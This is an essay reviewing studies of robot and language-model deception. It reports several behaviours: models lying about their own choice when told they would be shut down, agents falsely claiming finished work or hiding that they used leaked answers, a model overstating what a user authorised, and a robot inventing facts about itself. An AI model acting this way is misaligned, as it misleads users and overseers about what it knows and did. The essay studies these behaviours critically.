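People trusted the driving assistant less after it lied, but people can lose trust in a robot without thinking it was wrong to lie. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) had 498 online participants each read one of three stories about a deceptive robot, then asked them directly whether they approved of the deception. On average, readers approved when a caretaker robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. They disapproved when a robot pretended to be in pain, and disapproved most when a robot secretly filmed a guest.

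### Three stories about deceptive robots

Each story illustrated one of Danaher's three kinds of deception:

- **A lie about the outside world.** Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, asks her home robot when her husband Steven will be back. The robot knows that Steven died about three years ago and that reminding her could be painful. It tells her he will be home soon.
- **A pretended inner state.** A robot works in a home goods shop so that researchers can study how the staff adjust to it. While carrying a couch with a colleague, Anita, it remarks, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow." Anita is concerned and asks another worker to take its place.
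- **A hidden capacity.** Alex rents a holiday home in an area with recent robberies. The robot housekeeper appears only to clean, but it is recording video, including while Alex is there.

Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether its behaviour was deceptive.

| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not sure |
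|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 | 38 | 38 |
| Pretended pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 | 36 | 38 |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 | 12 | 32 |

Readers found the lie and the pretended pain about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points, so they evidently did not equate being deceptive with being wrong.

Readers mildly approved of the lie on average, but opinions varied widely. The standard deviation was 59 points, so some readers must have disapproved, perhaps a third of them. Some may also not have been rating the lie. When Rosero and colleagues asked what behaviour people had in mind, only 110 of the 169 who read about Maria clearly identified the lie.

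The results are consistent with Danaher's view that hidden capacities are the most worrying kind of deception. They fit less well with his claim that pretended inner states are mostly not deception, since more than half of the readers called the pretended pain deceptive. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about this story than about the others, because philosophers disagree about such cases, but they found no significant difference.

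### How readers justified the robots

Participants also answered the question "How would you justify what the robot did?" The table shows how many gave each main type of answer.

| Story | Common justifications | Mentioned programming or said robots can't deceive | Said it was unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | Preventing harm (64), sparing Maria's feelings (34) | 14 | 10 |
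| Pretended pain | Bonding with co-workers (44), research (1) | 46 | 38 |
| Secret filming | Security (23), checking the cleaning (15) | 25 | 58 |

One reader wrote of the robot's answer to Maria, "Lying is the least bad option." But the question asked for a justification, so people could suggest one without accepting it, as some of the 38 who gave a reason for the filming may have done. The number who refused to justify the robot is more informative, and it was almost six times as high for the filming as for the lie.

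Most readers thought that nobody except the robot had deceived anyone in the stories about the lie to Maria (132 people) and the pretended pain over the couch (123 people). Only 32 thought so about the filming, for which 111 named the owner or manager of the house. Readers named programmers less often, 36 times for the lie, 21 for the pretended pain and 16 for the filming. So people look beyond the robot when they can see who might gain, but few think its programmer deceived anyone. They might still hold the programmer responsible in some other way, which the question did not cover.

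### The type of deception or the motive

These results do not show that people generally accept robots' lies about the outside world, because the stories also differ in setting, motive and outcome. The robot lies to Maria to spare her pain, and the story rules out some alternatives, since she will probably ask again if the robot ignores her and it can't consult her doctor every time. Readers of the filming story learn of no benefit to Alex. In the shop, the pretence inconveniences the worker who has to carry the couch, whereas Maria's story ends before she starts waiting for Steven.

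Nico's false announcements in rock-paper-scissors were also about the outside world, but they helped the robot win, and players rated those games as less fair and less honest. This suggests people's acceptance of a robot's lie depends at least as much on its motive as on what the lie is about.

Two more stories about Maria could test this. In one, the robot would tell her that Steven was on his way so that she would stop interrupting its housework. In the other, it would comfort her by saying that it missed him too. If readers rejected the selfish lie and approved of the pretended feeling, the motive would explain their judgments better than the type of deception. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using several stories for each type.

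### Pills, swimming lessons and board games

Cruz and colleagues, a team mainly from Penn State and Georgia Tech, compared different situations and also compared robots with human deceivers. Their question about false encouragement in pill sorting belonged to a set of three online surveys. In one survey, 86 people read about a human deceiver. In another, 82 people read about a robot, and in the third, 78 people read about a robot and watched videos of it. Everyone considered four situations:

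- An instructor gives false encouragement to an older adult who is sorting pills badly.
- A swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but does not intend to.
- An opponent lets an older adult win at Connect 4, a game in which players try to line up four discs, by playing badly on purpose or allowing them to cheat.
- An opponent does the same for a child.

The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted the deception. No survey included a video of the swimming lesson, because the researchers did not want to stage a dangerous scene with a child.

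| Situation | Human deceiver, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming lesson | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| Game with an older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Game with a child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Most answers opposed deception when someone could get hurt, while at least half accepted it in a game. But the scenarios also differed in how the robot deceived people. The pill instructor and the swimming teacher say something false, whereas an opponent can throw a game in silence. People may be more tolerant of a thrown game than of a spoken lie. A better comparison with the pills would be a robot that told a weak Connect 4 player, "That was an excellent move." Cruz and colleagues also warn that the wording could matter, since only the low-risk descriptions included the word "game".

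The researchers conclude that people who only read about a deception judge it much the same whether a robot or a human commits it. Their counts make this doubtful for the game with a child, where acceptance was 20 percentage points lower for the robot than for the human. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, even if each person is counted only once. But the researchers surveyed the groups at different times and did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

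Each person answered several versions of the same situation, in which the learner was calm or frustrated and doing well or badly. The main tests treated these answers as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. Opposition to the lies about pills was so strong that this hardly matters, but the evidence that most people accept a robot's deception in a game is weak, because it was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

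In their comments, people objected to more than dishonesty. Some thought that a child who always won would never learn to play or to lose gracefully, and some thought that letting an older adult win was patronising. Among comments about pills in the text survey, 38% of those that rejected all deception by the robot included the view that a robot must always tell the truth. In the survey about a human instructor, 24% of such comments included the view that lying is wrong. Some people may therefore hold robots to a stricter rule than humans.

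### Reading about a lie and being told one

People who read a story about a robot's lie know things that the person hearing the lie does not. Readers of Maria's story know that Steven is dead, that the robot knows this, and that it has a kind reason for hiding it. Maria hears only that he is coming home. People who heard false statements from Nico or the robot in the memory game had no narrator to explain the robot's motive, and they often could not tell whether it was lying or faulty. Approval of a lie in a story shows what people think of it when they know why the robot told it.

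Readers also have nothing at stake, unlike the people who lost a prize to Robovie's false count. They often judge on behalf of someone unlike themselves. The average age was 37 in Rosero and colleagues' study and about 40 in Cruz and colleagues' surveys, but the lies were for a woman with dementia, a 70-year-old or a child. People might answer differently if asked whether a robot should lie to them when they are old.

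Meeting a robot does not necessarily make people less tolerant of its deception. In a field study described in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, older adults spent time with an emotionally expressive robot, and 21% considered it emotionally deceptive. By comparison, 55% of those who read about the robot with the couch called its behaviour deceptive. But the researchers in the field study had deliberately kept the emotional deception mild, and all the participants who noticed it were at least moderately attached to the robot. After playing ShakeTime!, people were more accepting of lying by the game's referee than by robots in general. The older adults in the false-praise experiment gave nearly neutral answers to broad statements about robot honesty.

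Watching a video of a robot lying is not the same as being lied to, because the viewer sees it happen to someone else. In Cruz and colleagues' surveys, acceptance was higher with video than with text in the scenario about pills, but lower in the one about a game with an older adult.

Hospitals and families have to decide beforehand whether a robot may lie, and readers' opinions can help them decide. The most relevant opinions would come from the people the robot might lie to. Someone with early dementia, for example, could say whether they would later want a robot to tell them the truth about a death.

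### The case for white lies

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell defend some robot lies in their book chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues*. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, they describe honesty as a "standing norm", a rule that normally guides behaviour but can be overridden by a more important goal. For example, someone who praises a colleague's new haircut without liking it puts goodwill ahead of accuracy. Isaac and Bridewell argue that robots that work closely with people will need to be able to do the same, and that people would then see these robots as more like themselves.

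Isaac's strongest example is a murderer who asks a robot where to find the intended victim. If the robot cannot lie, it can at best stay silent, when a lie could send the murderer the wrong way. This is a good argument against banning all robot lies, but it does little to justify lying to a patient. The murderer has no right to the information and would use it to hurt someone, while a patient who asks how well she sorted her pills has every right to an answer and may need it to stay safe.

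The haircut example is closer to everyday care, but the colleague loses little by believing the compliment. Isaac and Bridewell also expect a robot that lies well to work out what other people believe and want, and to weigh its goals against norms such as honesty and politeness. The robot that gave false praise only had to count wrong answers, so their argument for socially skilled robots does not yet support robots that follow such a simple rule.

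Bridewell also thinks deception does not force false beliefs on anyone, because people can evaluate what they hear before they accept it. This is a fair point about a car salesperson's customer, but a much weaker one about Maria, who cannot remember that her husband is dead.

### People who cannot check what a robot tells them

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception in social robotics is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whatever the deceiver intended. They accept that some deception is harmless or even beneficial, as when a robotic seal comforts a person with dementia, although Cruz and colleagues describe them as rejecting all robot deception. Sharkey and Sharkey worry most about children and vulnerable older people who come to believe that a robot cares about them. Such people might neglect human relationships, reveal private information or follow unsuitable advice. Relatives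 might also visit less often because they think the robot provides enough company.

Sharkey and Sharkey write mainly about robots that appear to have minds or feelings, but their standard also applies to Maria. The lie may calm her or leave her waiting anxiously for Steven. It may also make it easier for her family to stay away. Readers' approval of the lie is not evidence about any of these effects.

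To prevent harm, Sharkey and Sharkey would put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as regulators do with medicines. Sensitive uses, such as the care of young children or vulnerable older people, could be banned until a manufacturer had convincing evidence of benefit. It would be hard to show today that spoken white lies meet this standard. The organisers of the 2026 workshop on ethical deception at IEEE RO-MAN write that white lies and deliberate errors can reduce distress and improve therapeutic or educational outcomes. Shim and Arkin's experiment gives some support only to the claim about distress.

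The strict standard also has a drawback. To find out whether lying to patients harms them, researchers would have to lie to patients, and an ethics committee might refuse to allow it. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge a similar problem with evidence about children, since it would be unethical to raise a child with only robots for company. If nobody can run such a study, a temporary ban could become permanent and deny some people a lie that would have comforted them.

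### Whether harmless lies wear down trust

*Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (Sætra, 2021) argues that even a white lie does some harm. If someone always says that their partner's outfit looks good, the partner can no longer rely on them for an honest opinion about clothes, though the couple may still trust each other in everything else. The same applies to a robot that praises wrong answers. Once a patient knows that the robot does this, its praise for correct answers becomes worthless too.

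Sætra also argues that repeated deception by robots could weaken trust between people, because those who discover that a robot has deceived them become more cautious, and their caution may extend to other humans. Over a much longer period, if robots exploit people's social instincts, evolution could favour people who respond less to social signals and are less trusting.

There is some support for the claim that people become more cautious towards the robot itself, since trust in the driving assistant fell. There is much less reason to assume that this caution spreads to humans. People might instead conclude that machines lie and that humans should rely more on each other. Sætra presents the wider effect as a subject for research. A study could test it by having people meet either a lying or an honest robot and then play the trust game with a human stranger. If those who had met the lying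 robot gave the stranger fewer tokens, distrust would have spread beyond the robot.

A lie can also damage trust when the person lied to never finds out. Maria may always believe the robot, but her daughter might overhear it say that Steven is on his way. The daughter may approve of the lie and still wonder whether to believe the robot when it reports that Maria has eaten her lunch. Readers of Maria's story did not have to rely on the robot afterwards, so their approval does not measure this loss of trust.

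Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, doubt that a complete ban on deception would make sense, because people naturally see human qualities in objects and become attached to them. This is a strong objection to banning every misleading impression a robot might create, but a weaker one to banning spoken lies, which designers can leave out as long as they write the robot's sentences themselves.

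### Deception that the rules allow

According to Sætra, deception is a betrayal only if the other person expects the truth, and players of a bluffing game don't. Rehm and André built a virtual agent that displayed emotions while lying to human opponents in a bluffing dice game. An opponent who loses by believing its bluff has lost fairly. In rock-paper-scissors, players may hide their next move but not misreport the result, so the robot Nico was cheating when it falsely announced that it had won.

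Even playful deception can reduce trust. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025), 91 people tried to take a pretend ice cream from a robot arm that kept pulling it away, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. People enjoyed these physical tricks more than a plain handover, but they trusted the robot less in most respects and felt less safe. The researchers had not told them to expect tricks, so trust might fall less among players who know from the start that bluffing is allowed.

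## Untrue statements by robots and agents that run on language models

A designer who writes every sentence a robot speaks can leave out lies. The designer loses that direct control when a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words, composes the sentences during the conversation. *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) reports that a robot arm made an unscripted statement about itself to a participant, with no information to support it.

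### An invented answer during small talk

Fifty-eight people, mostly university students and staff, each built a structure from plastic pipes and asked a robot arm for the yellow and green pieces. The arm only confirmed requests for half of them, while for the other half it also made small talk generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One participant asked whether it was the robot they saw when walking past an archway near another building. "Yes, that's likely me," it replied. "I'm often around here."

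The answer came about in five steps:

1. A speech-recognition service turned the question into text.
2. A simple search for words such as "yellow", "green" and "pipe" found no request for a part.
3. GPT-4o received the text, together with the conversation so far and a prompt (the designers' standing instructions). The prompt contained some fun facts about the robot and told the model to generate other information about itself from them.
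4. The model generated a reply that suited the question and the prompt.
5. A speech program read the reply aloud. Nothing compared it with a map or a record of where the arm had been.

The falsehood can enter at the fourth step. A language model gives every possible next word a probability based on the text so far, picks one, and repeats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply had a 60% chance of starting with "Yes", a 10% chance of starting with "No" and a 30% chance of starting with "I'm not sure". If someone had moved the arm to another city without changing the text, those chances would have stayed the same. A friendly "yes" was likely because it suited a chatty robot with instructions to elaborate.

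A liar has to keep track of the truth to say something else, as the ShakeTime! referee did, but the arm had no information about the archway to contradict. Its answer could even have been true by accident. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", for what people say without caring whether it is true, is closer to what happened here than "lie".

The false answer also differed somewhat from an ordinary error, such as misreading a hand in rock-paper-scissors, which comes from a failed attempt to measure something. Here the designers had asked the system to make things up, so some false answers were predictable, even though nobody could have known in advance what they would be. But when someone asked how many tasks it had completed that day, the same system said it was not sure of the exact number.

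Pineda and colleagues say only that the robot "sometimes" fabricated details. It had many opportunities to do so, because 15 of the 29 people who met the chatty version asked it questions that went beyond clarifying what it had said, 92 in total. The researchers do not report how the participant who asked about the archway reacted, or whether invented answers affected anyone's trust. People reported much more rapport with the chatty robot than with the other one, and one was touched by its reply to a story about misplaced holiday photos. An invented detail could easily go unnoticed in a conversation people are enjoying.

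The researchers recommend that anyone running such a study treat it as possible deception, get ethical approval on that basis, and tell participants afterwards that the robot's answers may be wrong.

Prompts for robots often seem to leave out what the robot cannot know. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, looked at ten recent studies of robots that use language models. Nine of the ten prompts gave the robot an identity, but none described its physical limits, what it could sense or what information it could access. The ten were a selection, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Ashok and colleagues propose that prompts include these limits and instructions for handling uncertainty. For the arm, the prompt might have included a line such as "You know nothing about other buildings, and if someone asks about them, say so." This would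 probably have made an honest answer more likely, but a model can still fail to follow an instruction.

### A test that separates lies from errors

To tell whether a model is lying, a researcher needs evidence of what it would say if nothing pushed it towards a falsehood. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) get this evidence by asking a model about the same fact with and without pressure to say something false. They define a lie as a statement *S* that differs from the speaker's belief *B*, made with the intent that the listener accept *S* as true. They treat inaccuracy separately, as a difference between *B* and the truth. They count any answer the model gives consistently without pressure as its belief, so they don't have to settle whether machines believe things as people do.

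Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page that ranks models on the test, explains the procedure with the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The researchers ask the model this question three times. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions to see whether the model's other answers fit. Separately, they put the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as (to invent an example) writing publicity for the zoo. Another language model then works out what each reply claims, and a program compares the claims. Since the zoo has no mammoths, the possible results are as follows:

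| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No mammoths | No mammoths | Honest and accurate |
| No mammoths | Mammoths | Lie |
| Mammoths | Mammoths | Honest but inaccurate |
| Mammoths | No mammoths | Lie that happens to be true |
| No mammoths | "Some people say so" | Evasion |
| Changes from one time to the next | Either | No belief, so no lie |

Ren and colleagues checked the method in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated results matched their labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the situation that had created the pressure, whether its previous answer had been a lie. Its replies matched the test's results in 83.6% of cases. The first check is more convincing, because the question itself may lead a model to say it lied.

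The test does not check for intent, which the researchers instead try to build into the situations. Its honesty score is the share of answers that are not lies, so dodging a question counts as much as answering it truthfully, and a robot with a high score could still mislead people by being vague. According to Scale Labs, evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of responses.

The test's result for the robot arm would depend on how GPT-4o answers neutral questions about the archway. If its answers varied, the test would find no belief and therefore no lie. But if it always answered that it was a computer program that had never stood near an archway, "that's likely me" would contradict a stable belief. Whether the statement was a lie would then depend on whether a model playing a character can lie, and the companies that use the test do not all treat that question the same way.

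### Current results, and the problem of role-play

Ren and colleagues list figures for ten models, which in March 2025 lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more often. Some later models did far better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's reports, gives honesty rates of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

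The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest on the test than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The decline comes from cases where a system prompt, written by a product's developer and usually hidden from the user, steers the model towards a falsehood. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it recognised the claims as false but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

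xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of only 1.90% for Grok 4.6, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. But xAI changed the grading so that a reply does not count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. An earlier xAI model for programming, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That was above the 50% limit that xAI had set for itself. The two sets of figures can't show how much of the fall came from more honest models and how much from more lenient grading.

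xAI's change makes sense for a user who asks a chatbot to play a conspiracy theorist, because that user knows what is going on. It makes less sense for robots. The person by the pipes heard the arm speak but had not seen its prompt, and so could not know that its stories about itself were part of a character. For a robot with hidden instructions, it seems fairer to ask whether the listener knows about the role than whether the model does.

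None of these rates estimates how often a model lies in ordinary use, because the test consists of situations designed to produce lies. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* makes the same point. It adds results for seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern, in which larger models are less honest than smaller ones, but two were much more honest than the pattern predicts.

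### Games with people

Meta's Cicero is the best-known early example of a language model that negotiated with human opponents. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make private deals and then all move at once, so nothing forces them to keep their word. In 2022 Meta reported in *Science* that Cicero had played 40 games online and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. A planning program chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to match those moves.

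Meta tried to make Cicero largely honest, but a survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues (2024) describes a game in which Cicero plotted with Germany against England and then promised to protect England. That looks like an unscripted lie told to win. Other broken promises are harder to judge. Cicero made a new plan every turn, so a promise it later broke may have matched its plan at the time.

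In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned language models and tried to identify the one that had permission to deceive, so they knew from the start that a model might lie to them. In a three-day public trial in Italian, players completed 415 sessions and found the deceptive model in 56.6% of them. If players were choosing between two models, that would be only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

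A simple statistical program found the liar 75.6% of the time using only surface features of the models' answers. The deceptive model's answers therefore contained signs of lying, but players were looking for the wrong signs. People could overlook the signs of unease in *RoboLeaks* in the same way.

Players could see afterwards exactly where the model had deceived them. How often they found the deception measures their skill, but not whether they minded it or would trust the model less in future. They had also agreed to play a game about lying, so their reactions would be a poor guide to how people respond when a robot that is supposed to help them says something false.

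### Games between agents

In most of the recent game studies, models play each other or answer fixed questions, with no human participants. These studies can show when models say false things, but not how people respond.

Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, found a neat way to catch a model that lies about its own choice. The model secretly picks an object from a short list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers then copy the whole conversation several times and ask about a different object in each copy. In an invented example, a model that has picked the banana should answer like this:

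| Question | Honest model | Model that denies its choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Is your selected object apple?" | No | No |
| "Is your selected object banana?" | Yes | No |
| "Is your selected object orange?" | No | No |
| "Is your selected object pear?" | No | No |

Across all four copies, the second model denied every object it could have picked, so it was lying, but someone who saw only one copy could not tell.

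The researchers ran the game with three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules, the second added that the model would lose if it admitted its choice, and the third added that a losing model would be shut down. The table shows how often each model denied every object:

| Model | Rules only | Can lose | Can lose and be shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
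| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

One added sentence in the instructions led two of the three models to give many more false answers. These answers fit the definition of a self-oriented lie, although the reason to lie came from that sentence instead of a payoff table like Wagner's. All three models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

The test may also count switching objects as denial. The model had to write down its selected object with every answer, so in each copy it could have switched to a different object and then truthfully said no. That breaks the rule against changing the object, but it is closer to cheating than to lying. Marioriyad and colleagues could separate the two by checking whether the object the model wrote down matched the one it was denying.

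*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) has a similar problem with changes of plan. Agents in a game about sustainability announced their next moves, and 44% of the announcements were false even when the agents had no permission to lie. With permission, 65% were false. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. The researchers compared each announcement with the agent's next move, so an agent that meant what it said and then changed its mind would also count as a liar. The 44% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the agents lied without permission.

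These models may usually mislead in conversation without lying outright. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few impostors hide among the other players. The impostors mostly equivocated. They deceived more when other players pressured them, but this rarely helped them win. In a bargaining example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95, 51% more, and called that a "fair price". The claim is clearly misleading, although people could argue about whether it is false.

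*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) compared GPT-4o agents with people at Mafia, a game in which a secret group lies to everyone else. An automated detector read transcripts of 35 games between agents and 28 between people. It identified the secret group less accurately in the agents' games, which Kao takes as a sign that the agents deceived better. But the detector was itself a language model, and human conversation might have been easier for it to judge for other reasons. For example, if all the agents wrote in the same bland style, the liars would be hard to find even if they weren't skilful.

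### False reports of finished work

Agents that do tasks on a computer usually leave a record of what they did, so their claims are easier to check than a robot's small talk. If an agent reports that a program passed all its tests, but the record shows that the agent never ran them, it may have invented the result, as the robot arm invented its answer. If it ran them and the output showed "3 failed", the correct result was in the text it was working from, so the claim looks much more like a lie.

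Anthropic used such records to look for final reports that contradict what the model did, which it calls lying about its own work. An automated classifier searched tasks from the models' training and flagged only clear-cut cases. On tasks shared by all the compared models, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of the models, and 0.18% of those by Mythos 5.1. The rates for the other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%.

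A rate of 0.18% is about one false report in 550 tasks. If the rate were the same outside training, someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would receive a false report about every four weeks. The rate outside training could be higher, because the classifier did not count doubtful cases, or lower, because training includes unusually difficult or faulty tasks.

Anthropic also tested its models in about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which another model played the user and a third judged the result. One measure was false completion claims, which Anthropic defines as saying that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 made fewer of these claims than earlier models, but it did not clearly improve at mentioning important facts or disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour.

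Omission may be a larger problem than false statements. In another test, Anthropic gave models programming tasks whose solution was already in the files, for example in an earlier version that someone had reverted. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. This is concealment rather than falsification, because the model finished the work and did not have to say anything untrue about it. But a user would reasonably conclude that the model had solved the problem itself. The 70.1% is not comparable with the 0.18%, because Anthropic chose these tasks to elicit this behavior. The test does show that a model with a low rate of false reports can still give many misleading ones.

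Anthropic has also started to look for evidence inside the model, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. It applied the tool mostly to conversations that its monitoring had flagged. In some of them, the model made something up, and the translation suggested that it represented the information as fabricated. If the translations are reliable, they could help separate lies from errors even where there is no record to check and no way to ask the model neutrally. But they come from a trained model and could be wrong. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model overstated what a user had authorised.

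There is less evidence about agents that deny a fault without being scripted to, after someone points it out. The robot in the 2017 trust-game experiment was following a script when it did this. The MASK test partly covers unscripted denials, since 11% of the examples in Scale Labs' private set test whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already produced. However, the model isn't making those denials to a real person.

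Most of this research has the same gap. Anthropic's figures come from training and from simulated users, so they do not show what real users do when they discover a false report. Real users might check everything the agent does from then on, or they might assume it was a glitch, as many people did with the robot Nico, and carry on. Users who assume a glitch in a software agent may be right more often than Nico's opponents were.

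A version of the pipe experiment could provide some of the missing evidence about robots. Half of the participants would meet an arm instructed to elaborate on its life story, and the other half would meet one instructed to admit what it does not know. After the task, the researchers would tell everyone which answers the arm had made up, and then ask for its help with another task. They would have to record every answer, because the arm would have no script, and two participants in the same group could hear different falsehoods, or none.
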